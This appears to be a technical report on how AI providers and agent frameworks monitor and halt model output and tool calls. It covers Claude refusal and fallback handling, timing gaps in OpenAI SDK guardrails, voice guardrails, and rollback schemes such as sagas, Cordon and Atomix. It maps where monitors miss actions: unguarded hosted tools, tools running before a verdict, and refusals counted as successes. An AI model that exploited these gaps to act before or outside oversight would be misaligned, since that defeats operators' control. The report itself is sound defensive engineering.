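Rewriting unsafe text takes longer than checking it. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens at a time. If the detector finds a problem, CARE discards those tokens and has the model try again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, the wait was 101 tokens.

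### What the benchmarks leave out

All these benchmarks consist of prompts and written answers, so they don't test tool calls. Even a complete command to delete a file may not show what else relies on that file. Splitting text into sentences also works poorly for commands. SentGuard's software has no special rules for decimal numbers, web addresses or code, so it can split a file name at the dot.

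The benchmarks are also weak evidence about agents that run for a long time. SentGuard was trained on examples of at most 2,048 tokens and StreamGuard on examples of at most 8,192. An agent writing 50 tokens a second reaches the first limit in 41 seconds and the second in under 3 minutes. Both monitors may work on longer text, but these results don't show it, and Wang and colleagues list longer contexts as future work for FreoStream. False alarms add up over a long run. At SentGuard's average rate, an agent would trigger about seven in 100 safe responses, and each could interrupt its work.

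The timing tests don't cover heavy load either. Yu and colleagues assumed no queue when they calculated SentGuard's delay. At 36 milliseconds per check, one copy of the detector can make about 28 checks a second if it handles them one by one. An agent writing 50 tokens a second needs five checks a second, so a sixth agent would start a queue. Processing several checks together would raise the limit, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure by how much. FreoStream's load is harder to predict because its slow model runs only when the fast one flags something. Wang and colleagues ran two copies of the slow model, and a burst of flagged responses could keep both busy while flagged text continued to reach readers.

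## Claude responses stopped partway through

Anthropic's recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, run alongside safety classifiers that can stop a response while the model is writing it. Azure's asynchronous filter reports which characters it has checked, but Anthropic's API sends a single signal at the end that applies to the whole response. Whether another model takes over determines what the developer's program (the client) should do with the text it has already received.

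### How the API reports a refusal

A streamed response opens with a message_start event. The content follows in blocks, such as a passage of text or a tool call. A message_delta event near the end contains the stop_reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* specifies that no other event supplies this value. The stop_reason is end_turn when the model has finished, tool_use when the client has to run a tool, and refusal when a classifier has stopped the response.

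The request still returns the success code, 200. The stop_details object usually adds a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a readable explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that both can be empty, so the client should check stop_reason instead.

A refusal can come before any text or after hundreds of words. At 50 tokens a second, a response that a classifier stops at its 800th token has been streaming for 16 seconds, and the user may have read 600 words. Unlike Microsoft, Anthropic gives no limit on how late a refusal can come, so a client should treat the whole response as unjudged until the stop reason arrives.

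AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes that model's refusal rates as "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models and advises customers to handle refusals as a primary response path. Some refusals are false alarms, since harmless security or biology work can also trigger the classifiers.

### Discarding the whole response

Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output as incomplete if no other model takes over. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that the client must reset the conversation before continuing, either by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the refusal or by clearing the history. Without a reset, the API will keep refusing.

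In effect, this requires the client to retract the whole response. The message needs no character positions because the range is always everything since message_start. It needs no version number either, because the refusal ends the response and no second correction can follow. The client avoids Azure's problem of matching offsets to text, but it has to discard any harmless text that came before the violation. Anthropic bills the discarded output at the normal rate.

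Anthropic's sample code empties the program's list of messages when a refusal arrives, so the next request starts without them. A developer who copied it would still have to write code to remove the text from a screen or a database. According to Feldman's *Handle model refusal in ACP threads*, if the model refuses a user's prompt, the code editor Zed shows an error and cuts the prompt from the history. If the refusal was for a tool call, Zed responds with a failed tool call.

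### Continuing with another model

Developers can instead have the API retry refused requests on another Claude model, a feature called server-side fallback. They can let Anthropic choose the model or choose up to three models themselves. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that Fable 5 can't.

If a classifier stops a streaming response partway, the API closes the open block and inserts a fallback block that names both models. The second model then continues on the same stream from the text already written, and nothing already streamed is discarded (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

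The result is different if the client asked for the response all at once:

| | Streaming | Not streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Partial text from the first model | Stays in the response | Left out |
| What the second model receives of it | The text, but no tool calls or reasoning | Nothing |
| Position of the fallback block | Where the second model took over | At the start |
| Cost of the partial output | Billed | Billed |

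The API can drop partial text from a non-streaming response because nobody has received it. In a streaming response, the user may have already read the text, and keeping it means the client doesn't have to retract it. Anthropic's rule guarantees only that the client's copy remains a valid part of the conversation, not that the text is harmless. If a classifier stopped the first model halfway through writing an attack program, the first half would stay on the screen. A product that can't accept this exposure should request the response without streaming, or hold the streamed text until the response ends.

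Developers who write their own retry may also be able to continue from partial text. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, some refusals come with a token that lets the client send the partial output to the second model, which picks up where the first stopped. The token expires after five minutes.

In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a single message can explicitly retract earlier messages and replace them. The *Agent SDK reference* describes a field called supersedes, which lists the messages that the new one replaces. The client should remove those messages from the display when the new one arrives.

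A client that ignores the field keeps both the original messages and their replacement. In June 2026, an automated code reviewer found this problem in charlesvien's *feat(agent): Sync claude adapter with upstream v0.44.0* (2026), an update to an agent program. The program displayed the replacement but had no code to remove the original messages. The reviewer warned that refused content could stay visible in the transcript or the saved log.

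### What to keep on the next turn

The API doesn't rely on its own copy of the conversation, so the client sends the history back with each request. After a streaming fallback, that history contains output from two models, and the client has to remove some of it:

| Block | On the next turn |
|---|---|
| Text from either model | Keep |
| The fallback block | Keep exactly where it appeared |
| Anything after the last fallback block | Keep |
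| Reasoning before the last fallback block | Drop |
| A call to one of the client's tools before the last fallback block | Drop |
| A call to one of Anthropic's own tools before the last fallback block | Keep if its result is there, otherwise drop |

The table refers to the last fallback block because a response can pass through several models. If the second model also declines and a third takes over, the second model's tool calls must also be removed.

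The first model's reasoning has to be removed because, as Bricken and colleagues explain, another model's reasoning blocks break the next call. The API also uses the fallback block's position to check the reasoning around it, and can reject a request if the block has moved. An unfinished tool call is unusable because its arguments are incomplete. A finished call could in principle stay, but the second model never received it and continued without its result.

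The promise that nothing already received becomes invalid therefore holds for text but not for calls to the client's own tools. Dropping a call from the history retracts it, even though the stream contains no message withdrawing it.

### A tool call that has already run

A client can run a tool call before the response ends. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* tells clients to assemble a call's arguments when its block closes, before the stop reason arrives. A developer who wants a faster agent might run each call then.

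Suppose a user asks an agent to warn a website's owner about a security flaw and then test the site's login page. The client runs each tool call as soon as its block closes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The first model writes "I'll warn the owner, then run the test." |
| 2 s | It finishes a send_email call, and the client sends the email |
| 3 s | It starts a run_command call for the test |
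| 4 s | A classifier stops the response, and the API closes the unfinished call and adds a fallback block |
| 5 s | The second model continues from the opening sentence |
| 7 s | It finishes its own send_email call, and the client sends a second email |

The second model sends the email again because it received only the sentence, which describes the warning as something still to do. The client can't fix this by adding the first email's result to the history, because a tool result has to name the call it answers and the client must drop that call.

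Waiting for the stop reason isn't enough by itself. The response ends with tool_use because the second model has called a tool, but the first model's call is still in the content. Anthropic's basic example runs every tool call in the response, so using it unchanged here would send both emails. The client should wait for the stop reason and then run only the calls after the last fallback block.

The client also can't assume that a closed block contains a complete call. At 4 seconds, the API closes the run_command block with its arguments cut off. The client has to check that the arguments are valid JSON and must not repair them by guessing the missing part.

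A client that runs calls early should keep a log of them separate from the conversation history. If the second model calls send_email again, the client can find the earlier email in the log and return its result without sending another. The new call will have a different ID and may be worded differently, so the client would have to match calls by something more stable, such as the recipient and the task. If the second model doesn't repeat the call, the client can mention the email in the next user message. Running calls early is much safer for tools that only look things up, because running them twice usually does no harm.

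The email would be just as hard to account for without fallback. The client would discard the response that contained the call, and a retry on another model would start again from the user's request. Anthropic protects its own tools, such as web search, from being repeated this way. If they ran before a refusal, the client can redeem the retry token only by continuing the partial response, so the finished calls don't run again. If the client retries without the token, Anthropic runs and bills those calls again. The developer has to build this protection for the client's own tools.

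### When the fallback model is overloaded

If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit (the maximum number of requests the customer may send it), the API returns the original refusal without attempting the fallback. The stop_details object then names a model that the client can try directly.

If the model that would write the replacement is overloaded, the API still doesn't let the first model continue. In that sense the request fails closed, while Azure's filter fails open. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the overload here affects the replacement model, not the classifier. Anthropic's guide to refusals doesn't describe what happens if the classifier is overloaded.

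A client with fallback turned on still needs code for discarding a response. If a classifier stops the first model after 800 tokens, the client keeps those tokens if the second model is available but must discard them if that model is overloaded. The client displays the tokens before it is known which will happen.

Developers can easily underestimate how much capacity they need on the second model. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API usually sends its later requests straight to the second model for about an hour, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. If 20 conversations a minute fall back and each sends 10 more requests within the hour, the second model receives about 220 requests a minute once traffic is steady. A limit based on the 20 refusals alone would be far too low.

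Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback. If the first model is overloaded, the API returns an ordinary error, even if the second model has capacity.

### Why error rates miss refusals

Operators often monitor a service by its error rate, the share of requests that return a status code in the 400s or 500s. A refusal returns 200, so it counts as a success. If the fallback model became overloaded and 300 of 10,000 users received refusals, this error rate would stay at zero. Batch jobs have the same problem, because the API marks a refused item as "succeeded". Server-side fallback doesn't work for batches, so the client has to find the refused items and resubmit them.

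Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and one for each response that a fallback model served, and raising an alert when the counts diverge. Sticky routing can distort this comparison because it sends some requests directly to the fallback model, without a refusal. If 100 refusals led to only 60 fallback responses, 40 sticky-routed responses would raise the second count to 100 and hide the failures. The client can exclude sticky-routed responses by checking their usage records, which have no entry for the model it originally requested.

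Unrecorded refusals can also distort safety research. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework Inspect, explains that a refused test is normally still scored and typically gets zero. This result looks the same as a failed attempt, so a researcher measuring hacking ability could mistake a classifier's intervention for a lack of skill. Inspect has an option that turns refusals into errors, but it is off by default. With fallback on, the second model may have contributed to a good score, so Inspect also records which model served each response.

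### A screen, a transcript and an agent

Continuing on the same stream is easiest for a screen and hardest for an agent:

| Consumer | Refusal with no fallback | Fallback on a streaming response |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Remove the whole response and show an explanation | Leave the text in place and, if useful, mark where the second model took over |
| Stored transcript | Mark the response as withdrawn and remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it | Keep the text and the fallback block, and drop the first model's reasoning and client tool calls from later requests |
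| Agent | Run no further calls from the response and account for any that have run | Run only calls after the last fallback block and account for any that ran earlier |

Discarding the response makes text disappear from the screen while someone is reading it. With fallback, the user may notice only a change of style, but the text that led to the refusal remains. An operator more worried about harmful text than about interruptions might prefer to discard the response.

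A transcript may need two versions. The version the client sends back to the API must omit the first model's tool calls, but the operator's log should keep them because they may be the only record of why the agent sent an email. That log may contain dangerous text, so the operator should restrict access to it and keep other models from reading it as ordinary history.

An agent can end up following both rules at once because its fallback setting doesn't carry over to requests that its tools make to other models. If a tool runs a second agent that has no fallback of its own and that agent refuses, the tool must discard the partial output, while the main agent's stream continues normally. The tool should then return an explicit failure so the main agent doesn't mistake half a response for a finished result.

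## OpenAI guardrails that run while the agent acts

OpenAI's Agents SDK is an open-source toolkit for building agents in Python or JavaScript. Developers who use it write and run their own checks, called guardrails, whereas Anthropic itself runs the classifiers that stop Claude's responses. By default, a check on the user's request runs at the same time as the agent, so the agent can delete a file before the check rejects the request.

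### Input, output and tool guardrails

A guardrail on an agent is a function that reads a request or an answer and returns a result with a true-or-false field called the tripwire. If the tripwire is true, the SDK raises an error and halts the run. The function can search for a banned word or ask a small, cheap model. OpenAI's *Guardrails* gives the example of a customer support agent whose guardrail checks for requests to do math homework.

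| Guardrail | What it checks | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's request | Alongside the first agent, or before it starts |
| Output | The final answer | After the last agent finishes |
| Tool | One tool's arguments or result | Before or after every call to that tool |

"First" and "last" matter because one agent can hand a conversation to another. If a support agent hands a conversation to a billing agent, the billing agent's input guardrails don't run.

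If a tool guardrail runs before a tool call, it can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message instead, or halt the run. A guardrail that runs after the call can replace the result before the model reads it. This can keep a password out of the conversation, but the tool has already acted by then.

Developers should test the sample code before they rely on it. In the JavaScript sample, the condition in the homework check is inverted, so it would block ordinary questions and let homework through. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has the correct condition, but its sample fails open. If the checking model returns no answer, the tripwire stays false and the agent continues.

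### A tool call at 0.8 seconds

*Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025) gives the example of an agent that manages files and has an input guardrail against deleting them. Suppose a user asks this agent to delete a folder. The agent needs 0.8 seconds to call its delete tool, and the guardrail needs 1.2 seconds to reach a verdict.

| Time | Parallel (default) | Blocking |
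|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The guardrail and the agent start | Only the guardrail starts |
| 0.8 s | The agent calls the tool, which begins deleting | The agent is still waiting |
| 1.2 s | The guardrail triggers and the SDK halts the run | The guardrail triggers and the agent never starts |
| Result | Some or all of the files are gone, and the agent has used tokens | The files are intact, and the agent has used no tokens |

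The Python edition of OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation warns that in parallel mode the agent may use tokens and run tools before the SDK cancels it.

The request was complete at 0 seconds, so all of this lag is computing time. A guardrail that took less than 0.8 seconds would have finished in time. But guardrail speed can vary between requests, so a check that usually takes half a second could still finish too late when the system is busy.

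Blocking makes harmless requests slower. If the guardrail takes g seconds and the agent takes a seconds, a parallel run takes max(a, g) seconds and a blocking run takes a + g. With a 6-second agent and the 1.2-second guardrail, the user waits 6 seconds in parallel mode and 7.2 in blocking mode. A gate that held back only the tool call would let the deletion start at 1.2 seconds if the request passed, compared with 2.0 under blocking.

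### What cancelling the run stops

Halting the run stops the model from writing more or starting another step. It doesn't restore deleted files or undo token use. If a tool is still running, the result depends on how the developer wrote the tool.

An asynchronous Python function pauses whenever it waits for something, such as a reply from a server, and Python can cancel it at a pause. A function that is deleting files might then stop with half of them gone. If the function has already sent a payment request to a bank, cancelling it only stops the program from waiting for the reply.

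Python can't interrupt an ordinary, synchronous function this way, so a synchronous tool runs to the end once it starts. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, the SDK has run synchronous tools on separate worker threads since version 0.8.0, and cancelling the task that waits for a thread doesn't stop the thread. Earlier versions ran these tools on the program's main event loop, which couldn't do anything else, including handle the guardrail's verdict, until the tool finished.

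If the deletion takes 2 seconds, a synchronous tool keeps removing files until the 2.8-second mark, 1.6 seconds after the guardrail triggered. By then the application may have told the user that it blocked the request. A developer who uses parallel mode should log when each tool call starts and finishes, and check that log before reporting that nothing happened.

### How developers got a blocking setting

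rach proposed in March 2025, less than a month after the SDK's first release, that the agent should always wait for its input guardrails. A maintainer, rm-openai, closed the proposal three days later because the behaviour was intended and documented, and suggested that developers who wanted to wait could run the check in their own code first. When rach asked for the reason, rm-openai answered that it was latency. If the request passes, the agent has already made progress.

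A later report by adeelmc, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, describes traces from version 0.1.0 in which tools ran after the guardrail had raised its error. This is more serious than a tool starting before the verdict, which is a known drawback of the parallel default, because it defeats the purpose of halting the run.

OpenAI has since merged three relevant changes:

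| Proposed change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Always wait for input guardrails (rach) | Closed without merging, April 1, 2025 |
| Add a setting to choose parallel or blocking (RVV-karma) | Merged, Python version 0.6.0, November 18, 2025 |
| Stop streamed tool execution after a known tripwire (seratch) | Merged, Python version 0.14.1, April 15, 2026 |
| Wait for parallel guardrails before resolving a turn, in runs without streaming (panilya) | Merged, JavaScript version 0.4.13 |

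The release notes reproduced by NewReleases list the run_in_parallel setting among the changes in version 0.6.0. It is true by default, so existing programs kept the old behaviour. RVV-karma (2025) also wrote documentation that recommends blocking mode to save money and prevent race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

The fix in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* addresses the kind of failure that adeelmc reported, but only for streamed runs and only after the SDK detects that the guardrail has triggered. It wouldn't protect the files in the timeline, because the guardrail hasn't returned a verdict at 0.8 seconds.

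The JavaScript fix, listed in NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13*, may go further. If resolving a turn includes running its tools, a run without streaming would now delay the deletion until the verdict arrived. But the Japanese edition of the JavaScript guide, OpenAI's *ガードレール*, still warned in May 2026 that tools may have run before a parallel guardrail triggers. Blocking mode is the safer choice for anyone who needs tools to wait for the verdict.

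OpenAI (2026) now accepts pull requests only from the project's collaborators, so an outsider could no longer contribute a setting as RVV-karma did. Anyone can still report a problem.

### Tools without a guardrail

Tool guardrails cover only function tools, the ones that developers define in their own code:

| Tool or call | Can a tool guardrail check it? |
|---|---|
| Function tools | Yes |
| Hosted tools: web search, file search, code interpreter, image generation, hosted MCP servers | No |
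| Built-in tools: computer control, shell commands, file patches | No |
| Handing the conversation to another agent | No |
| Using another agent as a tool | Not directly |

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. The exceptions include some of the most dangerous tools an agent can have, since a shell command can delete files just as a custom delete tool can. A developer could replace the built-in shell tool with a function tool that runs the command and attach a guardrail to it. Hosted tools are harder to replace because they run on remote servers. Arcjet (2026), which sells controls for agents, acknowledges that its controls don't cover hosted tools or handoffs either.

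### OpenAI's advice on blocking and human approval

OpenAI advises developers to use blocking guardrails when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel ones when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. If an agent only answers questions from a help page, a late guardrail verdict does little harm. For the agent with the delete tool, a blocking guardrail is worth the 1.2-second delay.

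Even a blocking input guardrail checks only the request. A user might make a harmless-sounding request to tidy a folder, and the agent might decide by itself to delete half of it. OpenAI therefore recommends putting a check next to any tool with side effects and requiring approval for actions such as cancellations, edits, shell commands and sensitive MCP calls.

To require approval, the developer sets needsApproval on the tool. When the agent calls the tool, the SDK pauses the run and returns the pending calls and the run's saved state. The application approves or rejects each call and resumes the same run. It can store the state in the meantime, so a reviewer can take an hour or a day. The pause also works when the tool belongs to an agent further down the chain, where the first agent's input guardrails don't help.

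OpenAI's sample prints "Approval required" for each pending call and then approves it without asking anyone. This keeps the example short, but a developer who copied it would have a log of dangerous actions that nobody had reviewed.

The advice is strictest for authorized cybersecurity work, such as testing a client's network for weaknesses. Before each sensitive call, the application should compare the target, the action and its arguments with the written scope of the job. It should deny anything outside the scope, send ambiguous or high-risk actions to a person, and block the call if the review times out or is unavailable. Developers have to build this themselves, because applications built with the SDK don't inherit the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

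### Streamed text reaches the user before the output check

Output guardrails always run after the agent finishes, so they have no parallel setting. They protect the user if the application waits for the verdict before showing the answer. But with streaming on, the SDK passes on the model's text as it arrives, as *Running agents* explains, so the user can read the entire answer before the guardrail starts.

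If the agent writes a 1,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second, the first words have been on the screen for 20 seconds when the check begins. Unlike with Azure's asynchronous filter, the whole answer is exposed before the check, however long it is. The application itself then has to remove the text.

The output guardrail also runs too late to stop any of the tool calls the agent made along the way. In JavaScript, it can read the final text and the other items the model produced in that turn, which helps it detect bad actions after they happen.

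OpenAI also publishes a separate Guardrails library. OpenAI's *Examples* labels the library's two options "Streaming (fast)" and "Blocking (slow)". A developer who wants something in between has to check the text in chunks. Approvals are simpler because a streamed run pauses for them just as any other run does.

### Voice agents

OpenAI's realtime agents listen and speak without a separate text stage. According to OpenAI's *Guide* for Python, they support only output guardrails, which check the transcript of the agent's speech every 100 characters by default. *Building Voice Agents*, OpenAI's JavaScript guide, also describes a final check on the complete transcript. It explains that a guardrail can often cut the agent off before the user hears the unsafe part, because speaking a sentence takes longer than generating its transcript.

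The opening words have the least protection. Suppose the model produces 200 characters of transcript a second and each check takes 1 second. The voice starts immediately and speaks 15 characters a second, or about 150 words a minute. The first 100 characters are ready after half a second, and the verdict on them arrives at 1.5 seconds, when the user has heard about four words. The verdict on the next 100 characters arrives at 2 seconds, well before the voice reaches them at 6.7 seconds. If the developer sets the interval to 500 characters to run fewer checks, the user hears about nine words before the first verdict. If the guardrail runs only at the end of a 2,000-character answer, the user hears about 27 words before the verdict.

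When a voice guardrail triggers, the SDK sends a `guardrail_tripped` event instead of raising an error, so an application written for text agents could miss it. The SDK clears the audio waiting to play if the connection uses WebRTC, as is usual in browsers, but over a WebSocket the application has to stop playback itself, or the user may keep hearing speech that the server has already cut off.

The application can delete the agent's words from the conversation history, but it can't edit past function calls. An interrupted response also has no final transcript. If the operator wants a record of what the user may have heard before the interruption, the application should save the pieces of transcript as they arrive.

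Checking what the user says is harder, because the transcript can arrive after the agent has begun to respond. Developers can turn off automatic responses and check the transcript before requesting a response. They can also require approval for tools, as with text agents. OpenAI's *Voice agents* also describes a chained design that turns speech into text, runs an ordinary text agent and generates speech only from an approved answer. The user waits longer for a reply, but the application checks every answer before the user hears it.

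## Holding back or undoing an agent's actions

With OpenAI's default guardrails, an agent can delete files before the verdict arrives, but waiting for a verdict on every call makes the agent slow. A developer can instead hold back some actions and prepare to undo others. Computer scientists developed three ways of doing this long before language models, for programs that might fail partway through a task.

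Suppose an agent at an online shop receives a request to change a customer's delivery address. It makes three tool calls at once, which edit a notes file on its own machine, update the address in the shop's customer database, and email the order details to the person who asked. The monitor's verdict on all three calls arrives 5 seconds later. If the verdict is "unsafe", perhaps because the person is an impostor, the shop wants to undo all three actions.

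### The output commit problem

Long-running programs save checkpoints, so that after a crash they lose only the work done since the last one. But some effects of that work can't be rolled back. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has handed to a customer. Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it has to make sure that no later failure can roll it back to a point before it sent the message. Researchers call this the output commit problem.

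For a monitored agent, an unsafe verdict takes the place of the crash. The agent can edit its notes file immediately if it keeps a copy of the old version, but it has to wait 5 seconds before sending the email. It also has to delay the database update, because other programs use the database and the agent can't roll them back.

Elnozahy and colleagues explain how rollbacks spread. If a program returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must return to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise, the receiver has a message that the sender has no record of sending. If the shop's shipping program had read the new address, it would have to undo any work based on that address, and so would any program that used the results. In the worst case, this domino effect takes every program back to its starting point. Systems can prevent it by coordinating their checkpoints. Agents that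 share work could save a joint checkpoint whenever the monitor has cleared all their output.

### External synchrony

A program that saves a file can wait until the data is on the disk, which is slow. If it continues at once instead, a power failure may destroy data it has already reported as saved. *Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) describes xsyncfs, a file system that avoids most of the delay without this risk. The program continues immediately, but the operating system holds its visible output, such as screen text and network messages, until the data is on the disk. The paper calls this external synchrony because, to an outside observer, the program seems to have waited for every write.

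The operating system has to track which output depends on which unfinished write:

1. When a program writes to a file, the operating system marks the program as dependent on that write.
2. If another program reads the file or receives data from the marked program, it gets the same mark.
3. The operating system holds all output from marked programs.
4. When the data reaches the disk, the operating system removes the marks and releases the output.

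Some connections are hard to trace. If a marked program makes a system call whose effects the operating system can't follow, the program has to wait until the write is finished. When programs share memory, the operating system treats every program that can read the shared part as having read it. The marks also can't follow data to another computer, so the operating system holds every network message from a marked program.

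Under this approach, the shop's agent could start its next task at 0 seconds while the email waited. The database update would also wait, because it travels over the network. A second agent on the same machine could read the edited notes and keep working, but its own emails would have to wait for the verdict on the first agent.

The slowdown was small for disk writes. On a test with many small files, xsyncfs came within 7% of the speed of a file system that doesn't wait for writes, and was more than 100 times as fast as one that waited safely for every write. On a busy web server, its throughput was within 8% of that of the file system that doesn't wait, and it added at most 33 milliseconds to the average request. A monitor with a 5-second lag would hold output about 150 times as long, so people would notice the delay.

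xsyncfs also shortens the wait by choosing when to write. It normally groups changes and commits them every 5 seconds, but it commits immediately if any output is waiting for them. With one client, a database ran 35% faster this way than when xsyncfs started a commit after every change. A monitor could likewise check most output in large, efficient batches and move a chunk to the front of the queue when an email depends on it.

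Disk writes rarely fail, so xsyncfs never needs to roll a program back, but a monitor may judge an action unsafe after the agent has moved on. Speculator, the earlier system on which Nightingale and colleagues built xsyncfs, is a closer match. It predicts the result of a slow remote operation and lets the program continue while holding its output. If the prediction is wrong, it restores the program from a checkpoint.

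### Sagas

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. A long transaction can hold up shorter ones that need the same data. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones that each take effect independently. If the sequence can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the steps it has already completed. For example, the compensating transaction for a booking would cancel it.

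If the shop used a saga, all three calls would run at 0 seconds. After an unsafe verdict at 5 seconds, the system would compensate in reverse order by sending a second email asking the recipient to ignore the first, writing the old address back to the database and restoring the notes file. The agent would not have to wait, but the impostor would keep the order details. The shipping program might also have printed a label with the wrong address during those 5 seconds.

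### What to run, stage or hold

The three methods suit different kinds of action. An action is reversible if the system can restore exactly what was there before and nobody else has used the result. It is compensable if a second action can correct the result, even if others have already seen or used it. It is irreversible if no later action can undo its main effect.

| Action | Kind | At 0 seconds | If the verdict is "safe" | If the verdict is "unsafe" |
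|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the notes file | Reversible | Stage: edit a private copy | Replace the real file with the copy | Delete the copy |
| Update the customer record | Compensable | Run: save the old address, then update | Keep the new address | Write the old address back |
| Send the email | Irreversible | Hold: put it in a queue | Send it | Delete it from the queue |

The update to the customer record is the hardest action to classify as one to hold or one to run. Output commit and external synchrony would both hold it, while a saga would run it. Running it makes sense if parcels leave once a day, because the system can correct the address long before anyone uses it. If the shipping program prints labels within seconds, the developer should hold the update along with the email.

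Whether an action can be undone depends on its environment as well as on the tool. Editing a notes file is reversible, but the same edit could be irreversible if another program immediately published the file on a website.

The developer also has to decide whether to release the email when it is cleared or when it is final. Under a strict reading of the output commit rule, the system would hold it until it is final. If verdicts are allowed to arrive up to 10 minutes late, the customer would wait 10 minutes and 5 seconds. Most shops would probably send a confirmation as soon as it is cleared, but the longer wait could be worthwhile for a large bank transfer. The system also has to keep the old address and notes file until the actions are final.

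### Undo for language-model agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, applied these ideas to language models early on. They argue that people can often judge an agent's action more easily by its result than by reading the code beforehand. Their system therefore runs the action first and lets the user undo it.

GoEx offers two kinds of undo for databases. It can keep the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the change, which guarantees a clean undo but can make other users wait. Or a language model can write a reverse operation, which GoEx tests on a small mock database. The model also designs the mock database, so the test could miss a problem the model overlooked. For files, GoEx can use Git, a program that stores earlier versions. GoEx can't reverse a sent email, so it limits the possible damage through permissions, for example by letting an agent read email but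 not send it. Patil and colleagues compare the point at which a change becomes permanent to a watermark in a stream processor.

Later systems record more about each step so that they can reverse it reliably. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind every action, so it can compensate for a step even if the agent that took it is no longer available. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) adds a graph of which steps depend on which. When a step fails, the system can roll back only the later steps that relied on it. At the shop, the graph would identify a reply that the agent had drafted from the edited notes.

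An undo also has to cover the model's context. If the system restores a notes file the agent edited but leaves the conversation unchanged, the agent will continue as if the edit were still there. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores the agent's context and environment together. The system also keeps information from the failed attempt, which could help the agent avoid repeating a mistake.

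Such features are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Checking a whole task before it takes effect

Some dangers appear only when several actions are considered together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to the team. Each action looks normal on its own, but the message may leak the key.

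Their system, Cordon, makes local changes in a shadow copy. The agent can read these changes as if they were real, while other programs still get the old files. Messages and other external actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each action used, so it can connect the message to the key even if the summary has reworded it. It then checks the whole task before any of it takes effect:

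commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Task T can take effect only if it satisfies the current constraints C, which cover the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. Its external effects E must also still be in the outbox, and its local writes W and deletions D must still be recoverable.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45 in time. The tasks were designed around the limits of existing defences, so Cordon's lead would probably be smaller on a more typical set. Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference within measurement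 variance.

Rollback was quick and more complete than with Git:

| Rollback method | Median time | Median number of file differences left | Trials in which the task could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

A Git reset leaves behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Cleaning removes them, but Git still failed in the task where the agent had changed file permissions. GoEx's Git option could have similar gaps.

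Approvals accounted for much of the extra time. When the risky actions were approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 without Cordon. When they were rejected, it took 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early.

### Releasing actions in the right order

Several agents may work on the same data, so a safe verdict on one action isn't always enough to release it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also waits for earlier work on the same data to finish. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, sometimes for a fee. It holds the email and notifies the agent that it is queued.

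Atomix numbers the agents' transactions in order and keeps a frontier for every resource, such as a customer record. The frontier works much like a watermark. It reaches a number only when all lower-numbered transactions on that resource have finished. Transaction T, with number e(T), can take effect when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change.

Suppose transactions 7 and 8 involve the same customer record. The frontier can't reach 8 until transaction 7 has finished, so transaction 8 has to wait. If transaction 7 changes the record after transaction 8 has read it, Atomix aborts transaction 8, which can then retry with the new data.

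Separate frontiers prevent unrelated tasks from delaying one another. When Mohammadi and colleagues replaced them with a single global lock, the wait per task rose from zero to 564 milliseconds with 16 agents and 2,369 milliseconds with 64.

Atomix doesn't judge whether an action is safe, but developers can add their own check just before a transaction takes effect. A gate could use this point to wait for a monitor's verdict. One of the tests included vetoes from such a check, along with tool failures, timeouts and other reasons to cancel a task. In each of 500 trials, the system should have stopped an email:

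| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
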